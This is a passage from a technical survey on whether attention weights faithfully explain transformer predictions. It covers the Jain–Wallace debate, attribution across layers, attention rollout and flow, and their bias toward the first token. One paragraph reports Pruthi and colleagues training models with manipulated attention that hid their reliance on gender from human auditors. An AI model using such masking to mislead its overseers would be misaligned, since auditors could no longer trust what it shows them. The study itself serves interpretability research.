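They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews from IMDb, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. On a task of distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

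Jain and Wallace then changed the weights directly, holding the hidden vectors fixed. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had held most of the attention. Next they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 0.69. On many texts, the divergence came close to that maximum. For a review that called a film a "waste of time", the model's original weights highlighted "waste", but they found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same strongly negative score.

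The null-space argument explains why different attention weights can give the same output. A two-label classifier reduces each hidden vector to a single number before predicting a label, so the vectors effectively have one dimension, as in the example with values 0, 1 and 2. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves at least 177 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. There were exceptions when the evidence was in only a few words. For example, changing the weights usually did change the output when the model detected diabetes in a hospital record.

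Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights identify which inputs to the attention layer matter, whatever those inputs contain. They set some weights to 0, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted label changed. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. When only one removal changed it, it was usually that of the highest-weighted sentence.

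Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the label changed, ordering them either by attention weight, highest first, or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, where each attended vector represented a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This makes it more likely that the near-perfect agreement Pascual and colleagues found between attention and gradients came largely from how they defined their score. Serrano and Smith's test does measure reliance, but only on the inputs to one layer.

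### The reply and its diagnostic test

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

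"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. It compared a BiLSTM that learned its attention weights with the same model trained with equal weights on every word, using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning the weights raised the score from 0.706 to 0.775 on diabetes records, but only from 0.960 to 0.964 on news articles. Where equal weights do just as well, showing that other weights also work proves very little, so the paper dropped the two news datasets.

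They then trained complete models to match the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible. This worked on all four remaining datasets, with an average divergence above 0.4 and F1 scores within 0.01 of the original's on each. These alternative attention weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text, but trained models produced them.

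The diagnostic test freezes the attention weights from each BiLSTM and uses them in a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, the simpler network should do well.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
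| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simpler network learned. The alternative weights did much worse, except on anemia, where they were more similar to the originals. This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights mark words useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because the test measures the performance of a different network. The last row gives Jain and Wallace some support, since a BiLSTM can evidently classify well while giving high attention weights to unhelpful words.

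Pruthi and colleagues, who had penalized models for attending to gender words, also studied how the models kept using those words. The BiLSTM passed information about the penalized words to neighbouring hidden vectors. On biographies labelled by the pronouns in them, it still classified more than 99% correctly when they set its attention to pronouns to 0. The accuracy of a model without an encoder dropped to about 50%. That model had compensated for the small weights with longer vectors, so vector norms might have revealed a reliance on pronouns that the attention weights did not show.

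The misleading weights convinced the three graduate students whom Pruthi and colleagues tested. The students saw predictions of whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, with words highlighted by attention. With ordinary attention, they thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the model still used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 for the originals. Because the experiment was small and the deception deliberate, it is better evidence about audits of a developer who has something to hide than about models trained in the normal way.

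### From one attention layer to many

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested classifiers with one attention layer (two in some of Serrano and Smith's models), and most of their evidence comes from recurrent networks. Their correlations and rates of changed labels are therefore weak evidence of the values to expect in a transformer with 144 heads.

The finding that attention weights hardly matter in recurrent text classifiers probably doesn't apply to translation or to transformers. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that equal weights barely affect text classification, and cautions that conclusions from classification may not apply to tasks such as translation. When Pruthi and colleagues forced equal weights on a recurrent translation model, its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 24.4 to 18.5. A BiLSTM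 classifier can work with equal weights because its recurrent part has already carried information between words, which a transformer can do only through its attention heads.

Transformers can also learn misleading attention weights, at least when training penalises attention to particular words. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on the biographies labelled by pronouns and reduced the classification marker's average attention to pronouns from 80.8% to less than 0.001%. Accuracy was still 99.9%, compared with 72.8% when they removed the pronouns from the data. They had also blocked attention between pronouns and ordinary words in every layer, so the pronoun information couldn't have passed through neighbouring words the way it did in the BiLSTM.

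Evidence from decoder-only models is thinner. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At a distance of five tokens, attention to these words rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, showed signs of getting worse in the larger LLaMA model, and had mixed changes in OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words matter through their hidden vectors and not through the attention they receive. That conclusion seems too strong, because training has already tuned the attention weights to predict text well. Moderately raising or lowering them should therefore make little difference on average, even if the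 model depends heavily on them.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that the dispute had missed an easier solution. They argued that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction can answer that question directly with saliency methods, which score the words using gradients, relevance propagation or deletion. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention against gradients when they could have used the gradients in the first place.

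They didn't present saliency as a complete answer, since some saliency methods give unreliable results and a list of separate scores can't show how words interact. Their main objection to using attention as an explanation was that the vectors it weights may already mix information from several words. They still saw good reasons to study attention, such as finding out what individual heads do.

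## How information from different tokens mixes across layers

In the first layer of a transformer, an attention head's input vectors are the token embeddings, so an attention weight on a position is also a weight on the token there. In every later layer, the vectors already contain information from other tokens. This mixing is the main reason local and global attributions differ. Bastings and Filippova raised it as an objection to using attention weights as explanations.

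A simplified decoder with three tokens shows the effect. Suppose each layer only averages the vectors that a position can attend to. After one layer, the first position still holds only the first token, the second holds equal parts of the first two, and the third holds a third of each. In the second layer, the third position again gives every position a weight of 1/3, so the tokens' shares of its new vector are

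$$\tfrac13(1,0,0)+\tfrac13(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)+\tfrac13(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)\approx(0.61,\ 0.28,\ 0.11).$$

The attention weights are equal, but the first token's share is more than five times the third's. In a real transformer, the shares also depend on the residual connections, the value matrices and the feed-forward blocks, so measuring them requires a method that accounts for all of these.

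### Hidden token attribution

Brunner and colleagues proposed such a method alongside their proof about attention weights. Hidden token attribution scores each input token by how strongly a hidden vector responds to small changes in that token's embedding. For the hidden vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the share of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\|\partial x_i^l / \partial x_j^0\|}{\sum_k \|\partial x_i^l / \partial x_k^0\|},$$

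where $x_j^0$ is the embedding of token $j$, including the information about its position. The derivative is a matrix, because each number in the hidden vector can respond to each number in the embedding, and the norm reduces this matrix to its overall size. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1. In the three-token example, the method would return exactly 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

Most gradient methods start from an output score, but this one starts from a hidden vector, so it doesn't need a task. Brunner and colleagues could therefore apply it to BERT without further training. They used 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase dataset, with 58 tokens per pair on average.

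| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

After a single layer, more than two thirds of the typical hidden vector's sensitivity is already to other tokens. The mixing is still uneven at the end, when a position's own token has about six times the 1.7% share it would have if all 58 tokens counted equally. Close neighbours contribute the most at every depth, but the contribution of tokens more than ten positions away grows in the later layers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives keep more of their own share than determiners and prepositions do. In one sentence about a business that "doesn't fit" a company's growth strategy, the vector at "fit" depended mainly on its neighbours in the early layers. In later layers, it depended mainly on "strategy" and on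 the same verb in the paraphrase.

These percentages depend on text length, since longer texts split the same total among more tokens. On a dataset whose sentences averaged only 11 tokens, a position's own token had a somewhat larger share.

The figures also measure sensitivity, not content. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise reading of a similar score for current language models. For a chosen direction in the model's final hidden vector, the gradient's norm is the largest shift in that direction that a tiny change of fixed size to a token's embedding could cause. A token can therefore supply much of a vector and still score low, if small changes to its embedding barely change the vector. For example, suppose a hidden vector is the single number $x_1 + 10\,g(x_2)$, where $g$ has levelled off at 1. If $x_1$ is 1, the second token supplies 10 of the total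 of 11, but its share by hidden token attribution is 0. So the 10.7% doesn't mean that about a tenth of the final vector's content comes from the position's own token.

### How a token with a small share stays recognizable

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether they could still identify the token a hidden vector started from. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to the original embeddings, then chose the token in the same text whose embedding was closest in angle to the map's output. In the last layer, this method identified the right token 93% of the time, compared with 1.7% for random guessing.

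This is compatible with a median share of 10.7% because the two tests measure different things. The lookup only has to choose the best match among about 58 candidates, and the map can ignore everything else in the vector. Suppose a hidden vector has two entries, the first 0.1 times a number that identifies the position's own token and the second 5 times a number from another token. The own token's share is 0.1 out of 5.1, or 2%. A linear map that drops the second entry and multiplies the first by ten still recovers the token perfectly.

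Something like this separation is plausible in BERT. A position's own embedding can travel upward through the residual connections, whereas content from other positions has to pass through the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which can change its direction. This would explain why the lookup fails for only 7% of tokens in the last layer, even though 30% are no longer the largest contributor to their own vector. Brunner and colleagues suggest that a position can gather context and still keep the essence of its word, but they leave open how the two are related.

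In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give a decoder-only model exactly the same hidden vector at the last position. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six language models. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden vectors of a single layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position in turn until one reproduced the vector there. This works however small a token's effect is, as long as it exceeds the numerical tolerance. Recovering a token therefore gives almost no information about how much of the vector depends on it.

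The 93% figure may not carry over to decoders if the test is limited to linear maps. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from hidden vectors in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word that the model splits into several tokens, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name or word. Their classifiers had to choose from the entire vocabulary, which is much harder than choosing among the tokens of one text. Given Nikolaou and colleagues' proof, the information is probably still there in a form that a linear classifier can't recover.

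### Attention compared with the original tokens

Pascual and colleagues applied hidden token attribution to single heads to compare attention weights with local and global attributions. They used 1,800 examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. They kept only texts of up to 64 tokens, so that a head's output could in principle determine its attention weights.

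Unlike the rank correlations, the Pearson correlations take the size of the scores into account. When attribution was traced to the layer's own inputs, its Pearson correlation with attention weights was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When it was traced to the original tokens, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median across heads was below 0.25 in each of the last four layers.

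Much of the high local correlation follows from how Pascual and colleagues define their score, so it is weaker evidence than they claim that the score tracks the flow of information. The fall in the global correlations is better evidence. Local and global attribution are measured from the same input in layer 1, so the gap between their correlations in later layers must come from the layers in between.

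The gap between positions and original tokens can also make attention maps misleading. On average, BERT's early heads attended mostly to earlier positions and its late heads mostly to later ones, as did those of the German and Arabic versions. Pascual and colleagues compare this to a person reading from left to right, which may describe where the heads attend but not which words they draw on. When they traced the late heads back to the original tokens, the contributions came fairly evenly from both sides. The vectors at later positions already contained earlier context, so a head that attended to the right also collected information from the left.

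They also looked at five patterns that Kovaleva and colleagues had identified in BERT's attention maps in 2019:

- vertical stripes, where every position attends to the same few tokens, mostly the special markers
- diagonals, where positions attend to themselves or their neighbours
- a combination of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where positions attend within their own sentence
- heterogeneous maps with no simple shape

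When the scores referred to the original tokens, only the blocks stayed clearly visible, and only up to layer 4. Stripes and diagonals faded into something close to the heterogeneous pattern, with somewhat higher scores near the diagonal. A block can survive only if the vectors within each sentence still consist mainly of information from that sentence. The early layers therefore seem to mix information within sentences before later layers mix it between them. Pascual and colleagues based this on individual examples and didn't count how often each pattern survived.

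### Do separators collect context for other positions?

Heads with vertical stripes put most of their attention on BERT's separator and classification markers, yet their attributions spread over the whole text. Pascual and colleagues conclude that the model stores general context in the separator's hidden vector and that heads attending to the separator collect this context. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators tend to have short transformed vectors where they get a lot of attention, so these heads may collect very little from them.

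Hidden token attribution can't settle the question. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative of a head's output $o_i$ with respect to token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j^0} = \sum_m a_{im}\,\frac{\partial x_m^{l-1}}{\partial x_j^0}\,W_V.$$

The separator's term contains its attention weight and the response of its hidden vector to token $j$, but not the length of its value vector. Even if that value vector were zero in a given text, so that the separator added nothing, the attribution could still show a broad spread of context. If the value vector were close to zero for every text, the derivatives would be small too, but the method rescales them to sum to 1, which hides their size. A head that adds a vector of length 0.01 can therefore have the same attribution map as one that adds a vector of length 10.

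Other evidence from BERT mostly counts against the idea that separators supply much context. Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to separators barely affects the model's predictions. The peak in attention to separators also disappears in effective attention. Brunner and colleagues traced a separator in only one sentence pair, and its hidden vector came mostly from the classification marker and nearby tokens rather than from the text as a whole.

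The claim that such positions can store context has better support, although the evidence comes from decoder-only models and ordinary punctuation. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OPT, Phi and Llama models to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden vectors at a single position. Determiners and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, while nouns gave some of the worst. Removing punctuation from the input also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy, from 0.430 to 0.419 on MMLU and from 0.388 to 0.359 on a test with long texts. This drop is weak evidence of storage, since text without punctuation is harder to read and unlike most of the training data. The reconstructions are stronger evidence, but they show only that the information is present, not that any head uses it.

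Separators may well hold some context, but there is little sign that BERT's heads move much of it to other positions. One could test this by replacing the separator's value vector in these heads with its average over many texts, which would remove the information specific to each text. If the heads use that vector to collect context, the later hidden vectors and the predictions should change noticeably.

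### Mixing in decoder-only models

BERT is an old, small encoder, and its percentages may not apply to current decoder-only models, where information can only move forward through the text. Stacking layers under this rule favours early tokens, as in the three-token example. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token's share approaches 1 at every position as layers are added. Their proof covers networks made only of attention layers, without the residual connections that let a position keep its own content, so the share shouldn't approach 1 in real decoders. Adding layers also increased the preference for early positions in small attention-only networks that they trained to retrieve labels. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset this preference.

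Attention sinks probably slow mixing. Barbero and colleagues measure mixing with the norm of the same derivative, without normalizing it. To estimate it in Gemma 7B, they changed one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other hidden vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start-of-text marker that serves as the sink. However, removing the marker may also break the model, which could account for some of the extra spread. When they removed it from small models trained with the marker always in first place, the loss rose from about 2.7 to more than 7.5.

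Mixing also seems to vary with depth. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe three phases in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Attention is broad in roughly the first fifth of the layers, goes mostly to sinks until about 85% of the way through, and then focuses on nearby positions. They measure mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a position spreads its attention evenly. This local measure ignores the length of the value vectors and what the attended vectors already contain. A low score in the middle layers means that these layers add little from other positions, but the hidden vectors still carry whatever the early layers mixed into them.

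The three phases may not occur in every transformer either. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same phases in a standard transformer but no clear middle phase in models with gated attention. Models with such gates, like Qwen3.5, may therefore mix information in a different pattern across layers.

A simpler way to measure how much of a token remains is to split a hidden vector into the token's embedding and everything the layers have added. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) does this for GPT-2 Medium. The embedding has a length of about 3.1, while the added part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23, so the embedding's share of the summed lengths falls from about 33% to 24%. The decline is slower than in BERT, but the BERT figures measure sensitivity rather than length, so the two can't be compared directly. The added part also includes what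 the feed-forward blocks compute from the token itself, so not all of it is context.

A decoder's hidden vector has to hold both context for later positions and the model's prediction of the next token. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) separated these two jobs in small models by giving each its own hidden state. The state that stores context kept information about the previous token up to its final layer, while the predicting state lost it in the later layers. In an ordinary decoder, a single vector does both jobs, so a token's declining share of that vector near the output may partly reflect the growing prediction rather than further mixing.

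The closest recent counterpart to Pascual and colleagues' comparison is more favourable to attention. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) scored each token in a text by the attention it received, summed over all 336 heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B and all attending positions. They compared these scores with the size of the derivatives of the model's output logits with respect to each token. After they removed the effect of position, the average rank correlation across 85 documents was 0.534. It rose to 0.635 when they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector.

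This is compatible with the low correlations in BERT's later layers, because summing over heads and positions can average out mismatches in single heads, leaving a ranking of which tokens matter to the model overall. Much of that ranking seems to come from the text itself. Maiorca and colleagues also computed derivatives for Mamba and RWKV-4, language models without attention, and these agreed with the average attention of transformers about as well as a transformer's own derivatives did. The summed scores may help find influential tokens with little compute, but they can't be used to identify which earlier token influenced a particular prediction.

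## Attention rollout and attention flow

Using attention weights to trace a position in a later layer back to the original tokens requires combining the weights from every layer in between. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow for this purpose in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Both methods need only the attention weights from a single run of the model. They represent the model as a network with one node for each position in each layer, and the attention weights set the strength of the links between neighbouring layers.

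### How the two methods work

Both methods prepare the weights in the same way. For each layer $l$, they average the attention matrices of all the heads into one matrix $A^l$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. They then average this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$R^l = \tfrac12 A^l + \tfrac12 I$$

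The identity matrix represents the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema reason that a layer turns its hidden vectors $X$ into $X + AX = (A + I)X$, and halving $A + I$ makes each of its rows sum to 1 again. The equal split comes from this simplification, not from measurement. A real layer adds transformed vectors, which can be much longer or shorter than the hidden vectors they come from, so attention may supply far more or far less than half of the result.

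Attention rollout multiplies the prepared matrices:

$$\text{rollout}^L = R^L R^{L-1} \cdots R^1$$

Row $i$ of the product estimates each token's share of the hidden vector at position $i$ after layer $L$, and the shares sum to 1. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route from a token to the position and adds up the results for all routes, so a route with two links of 0.5 contributes 0.25. To score a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention matrix by the rollout of the layers below, because the head's input already combines the output of all the heads beneath it.

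Attention flow uses the same links but treats their weights as capacities. For each token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest amount that can travel from the token to the position without exceeding any link's capacity. Whatever enters an intermediate point must also leave it. A route can carry only as much as its smallest capacity allows, so two consecutive links of 0.5 carry 0.5, whereas rollout would multiply them to get 0.25. Routes that share a link also share its capacity. The algorithm computes each token's flow separately, with every link at full capacity, so the scores need not sum to 1.

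Flow is much slower than rollout on long texts. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the number of steps grows as $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow. The rollout estimate applies to following a single position, since multiplying full matrices in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps per layer. For a text ten times as long, rollout from one position takes about 100 times as many steps, and flow takes about 10,000 times as many.

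### An example with three tokens

In an example decoder with two layers and one head per layer, position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 in layer 2 with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The rows of the layer 1 attention matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). In layer 2, position 3 thus attends mostly to position 2, which attended mostly to token 1 in layer 1.

After averaging with the identity matrix, position 3's row in layer 2 is (0.05, 0.4, 0.55), and the rows in layer 1 are (1, 0, 0), (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Rollout gives

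$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.4\,(0.45, 0.55, 0) + 0.55\,(0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.285,\ 0.275,\ 0.44).$$

In attention flow, token 1 has three routes to the output, one through each position in the middle. The lowest link capacities on these routes are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. The routes share no links, so the maximum flow is the sum, 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.50 for token 2 and 0.55 for token 3.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
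|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product without the identity matrix | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Rollout | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.44 |
| Flow | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

All four rows come from the same attention weights. The last layer's attention is highest for token 2, the plain product is highest for token 1, and rollout is highest for token 3, while flow gives the three tokens nearly equal scores.

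### How much the residual assumption decides

Rollout and the plain product differ only because rollout includes the identity matrix. Suppose attention supplies a share $\lambda$ of each layer's result and the residual connection supplies the rest, so that $R^l = \lambda A^l + (1-\lambda) I$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.2$ gives (0.08, 0.16, 0.75) and $\lambda = 0.8$ gives (0.59, 0.22, 0.19). Token 1 scores higher than token 3 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.59, which isn't far from rollout's fixed value of 0.5.

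Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated the share for each layer instead of fixing it. Their formula compares the lengths of the hidden vectors before and after the attention output joins them:

$$\lambda = \frac{\|X_{\text{after}}\| + \|\text{attention output}\| - \|X_{\text{before}}\|}{2\,\|X_{\text{after}}\|}$$

This method averages two measures of attention's contribution, the length of its output vector and how much adding that vector lengthens the result. If the output mostly cancels what was there before, attention gets less credit than it would from the length of its output alone.

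Herasimchyk and colleagues then predicted how much each position in a text influences the final position, on average over many texts, and compared the predictions with gradients in ten decoder-only models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured error as how far influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. The mean error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the estimated shares, so rollout's standard correction was hardly better than none. However, they used attention patterns averaged over texts, with the effects of content largely removed, so their result is about which positions get credit on average. A better $\lambda$ might still leave rollout highlighting the wrong words in a particular sentence.

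### Tests on small encoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small encoder with six layers and eight heads per layer. They had trained it to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

To measure reliance, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these changes with the scores that each method assigned to the tokens from the classification marker, using 2,000 sentences. The average rank correlations were:

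| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow track what the model relies on far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as either method at its best, without combining layers. Someone examining a new model wouldn't know in advance to read the first layer, so rollout and flow still have an advantage, though it is smaller than the gap in the last column.

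The first column also shows the effect of the identity matrix. In layer 1, both methods simply halve every raw attention weight and add 0.5 to the marker's score for itself. Halving doesn't change the order, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the added 0.5, which moves the marker up the ranking.

The results on a pretrained model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients on 100 examples, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the sentiment of film reviews. The rank correlations in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The same comparison on the verb model gave 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. The good results on the verb model are therefore weak evidence about larger models trained on ordinary text. The low correlations don't prove that rollout misses what DistilBERT relies on, though, because gradients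 measure sensitivity.

Their individual examples also gave mixed results. For "the article on NNP large systems", where "NNP" stands for a proper noun, the model correctly chose a singular verb. Rollout and flow gave high scores both to the subject, "article", and to "systems", which would take a plural verb. When BERT filled in the missing pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", both methods favoured the person who matched its choice, but only flow did so in "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love".

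### What rollout leaves out

Rollout corrects for mixing across layers, but it has the same blind spots as the attention weights that it multiplies:

- **Value vectors.** Attention sinks get large scores even when their value vectors are almost zero.
- **Sign.** Every weight is positive, so two routes can only add up and never cancel out.
- **Differences between heads.** If one head attends only to token 1 and another only to token 2, the average is 0.5 each, even if the second head's output is a hundred times as long.
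- **Feed-forward blocks.** They can strengthen or erase what a position has gathered from a particular token.
- **The predicted class.** Rollout stops at a hidden vector and never uses the output scores. A film review gets the same map whether the question is why the model called it positive or why it didn't call it negative.

Attention flow has all of these limitations too. Some later methods still multiply matrices across layers but change the matrices they multiply. GlobEnc uses scores that account for vector norms, residual connections and layer normalization. Gradient-weighted rollout weights attention by the gradient of the predicted class's score.

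### The drift toward the first token

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow only on encoders. They warned that in decoders, causal masking, which stops positions from attending to later ones, would bias both methods toward the start of the text.

A decoder with two tokens is enough to show why. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0). Suppose the second position always attends evenly, with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Averaging with the identity matrix turns these into (0.25, 0.75). The second token can reach the top of position 2 only by staying there in every layer, because position 1 never receives anything from it. After $L$ layers, its share is

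$$0.75^L,$$

which is 0.42 after three layers, 0.06 after ten and 0.0001 after 32. Rollout thus gives the first token 99.99% of the credit, although no layer preferred it.

The same happens in longer texts. Suppose every later position gives the first one an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in every layer. Averaging with the identity matrix halves this to $\varepsilon/2$. In each layer, at least that fraction of each later position's new vector comes from the first position, which contains only the first token. Each layer therefore multiplies the upper bound on the other tokens' combined share by $1 - \varepsilon/2$, so after $L$ layers that share is at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^L$.

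Attention sinks speed up rollout's shift of credit to the first token. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives an average attention weight of 0.708. If every later position gave it that weight in all 32 layers, rollout would assign less than a millionth of the credit to the rest of the text.

Herasimchyk and colleagues extended Wu and colleagues' proof about the first token to networks with residual connections, and found that these connections don't necessarily prevent the first token from taking over. If attention's share $\lambda$ is fixed at any value above zero, the first token's share still approaches 1 as layers are added. Its limit is below 1 only if $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough from layer to layer that its sum over all layers is finite. Wu and colleagues proved that the first token also takes over when each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, because the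 first token's information can move forward in several hops. A narrower window slows this down.

In trained models, the gradients that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured were typically high at both ends of the text and lower in the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. In Chowdhury's formula for even attention, the last token keeps a share of $(1-\lambda)^L$ through residual connections alone, where $\lambda$ is attention's share in each layer and $L$ is the number of layers. With $\lambda = 1/2$ and 24 layers, that is about 6 in 100 million, far too little to produce the spike that Chowdhury measured at the last token. Attention's real share in that model must therefore have been much smaller than the half that rollout assumes.

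Flow favours early tokens for a different reason. Under causal masking, a token at position $s$ can reach the final position $t$ only through positions $s$ to $t$. Its flow therefore can't exceed the sum of the last layer's capacities from those positions:

$$\text{flow}(s) \le \sum_{j=s}^{t} R^L_{tj}$$

An earlier token has more positions in this sum, so its limit is always higher. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) found that flow exactly equaled this limit in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. In that model, a token's flow depended only on its position and the last layer's attention, so the other 27 layers had no effect on it. Across three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

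Jin and colleagues tested which attribution scores predict how much a model relies on a token. They replaced tokens in prompts for the Qwen3 models and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and measured the change in the answer's score. Most of the prompts asked the model to look up an item in a list, and the rest asked questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Rollout and flow add up many routes from each token to the final position, and early tokens have far more of them. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the final position has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$.

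Their alternative, RIFT, scores each token by its best route. It treats the inverse of each link's weight as a resistance, adds the resistances along each route and takes the inverse of the smallest total. In the three-token example, the scores are 0.21, 0.23 and 0.33. The rank correlation between RIFT scores and the effect of replacing tokens was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the model and task. RIFT beat rollout, flow and simple distance from the end of the prompt in every planned comparison, by at least 0.23.

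RIFT also averages the heads and uses the fixed half for the residual connection, so adding up routes seems to explain much of the poor performance in these tests. The tasks suited a single-route method, though, because in 94% to 100% of the prompts the best route from the token containing the answer reached the final position in one jump. A different score might do better on a task where the answer depends on many words together.

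Another option is to correct for position. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rescales flow in decoders so that every token would get the same score if all the attention weights were equal. This removes the advantage of tokens with more routes, but it can't restore information about content lost in the flow calculation. When flow equals its limit, dividing it by the number of positions in the sum gives only the average of the last layer's weights over those positions.

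### Generalized Attention Flow

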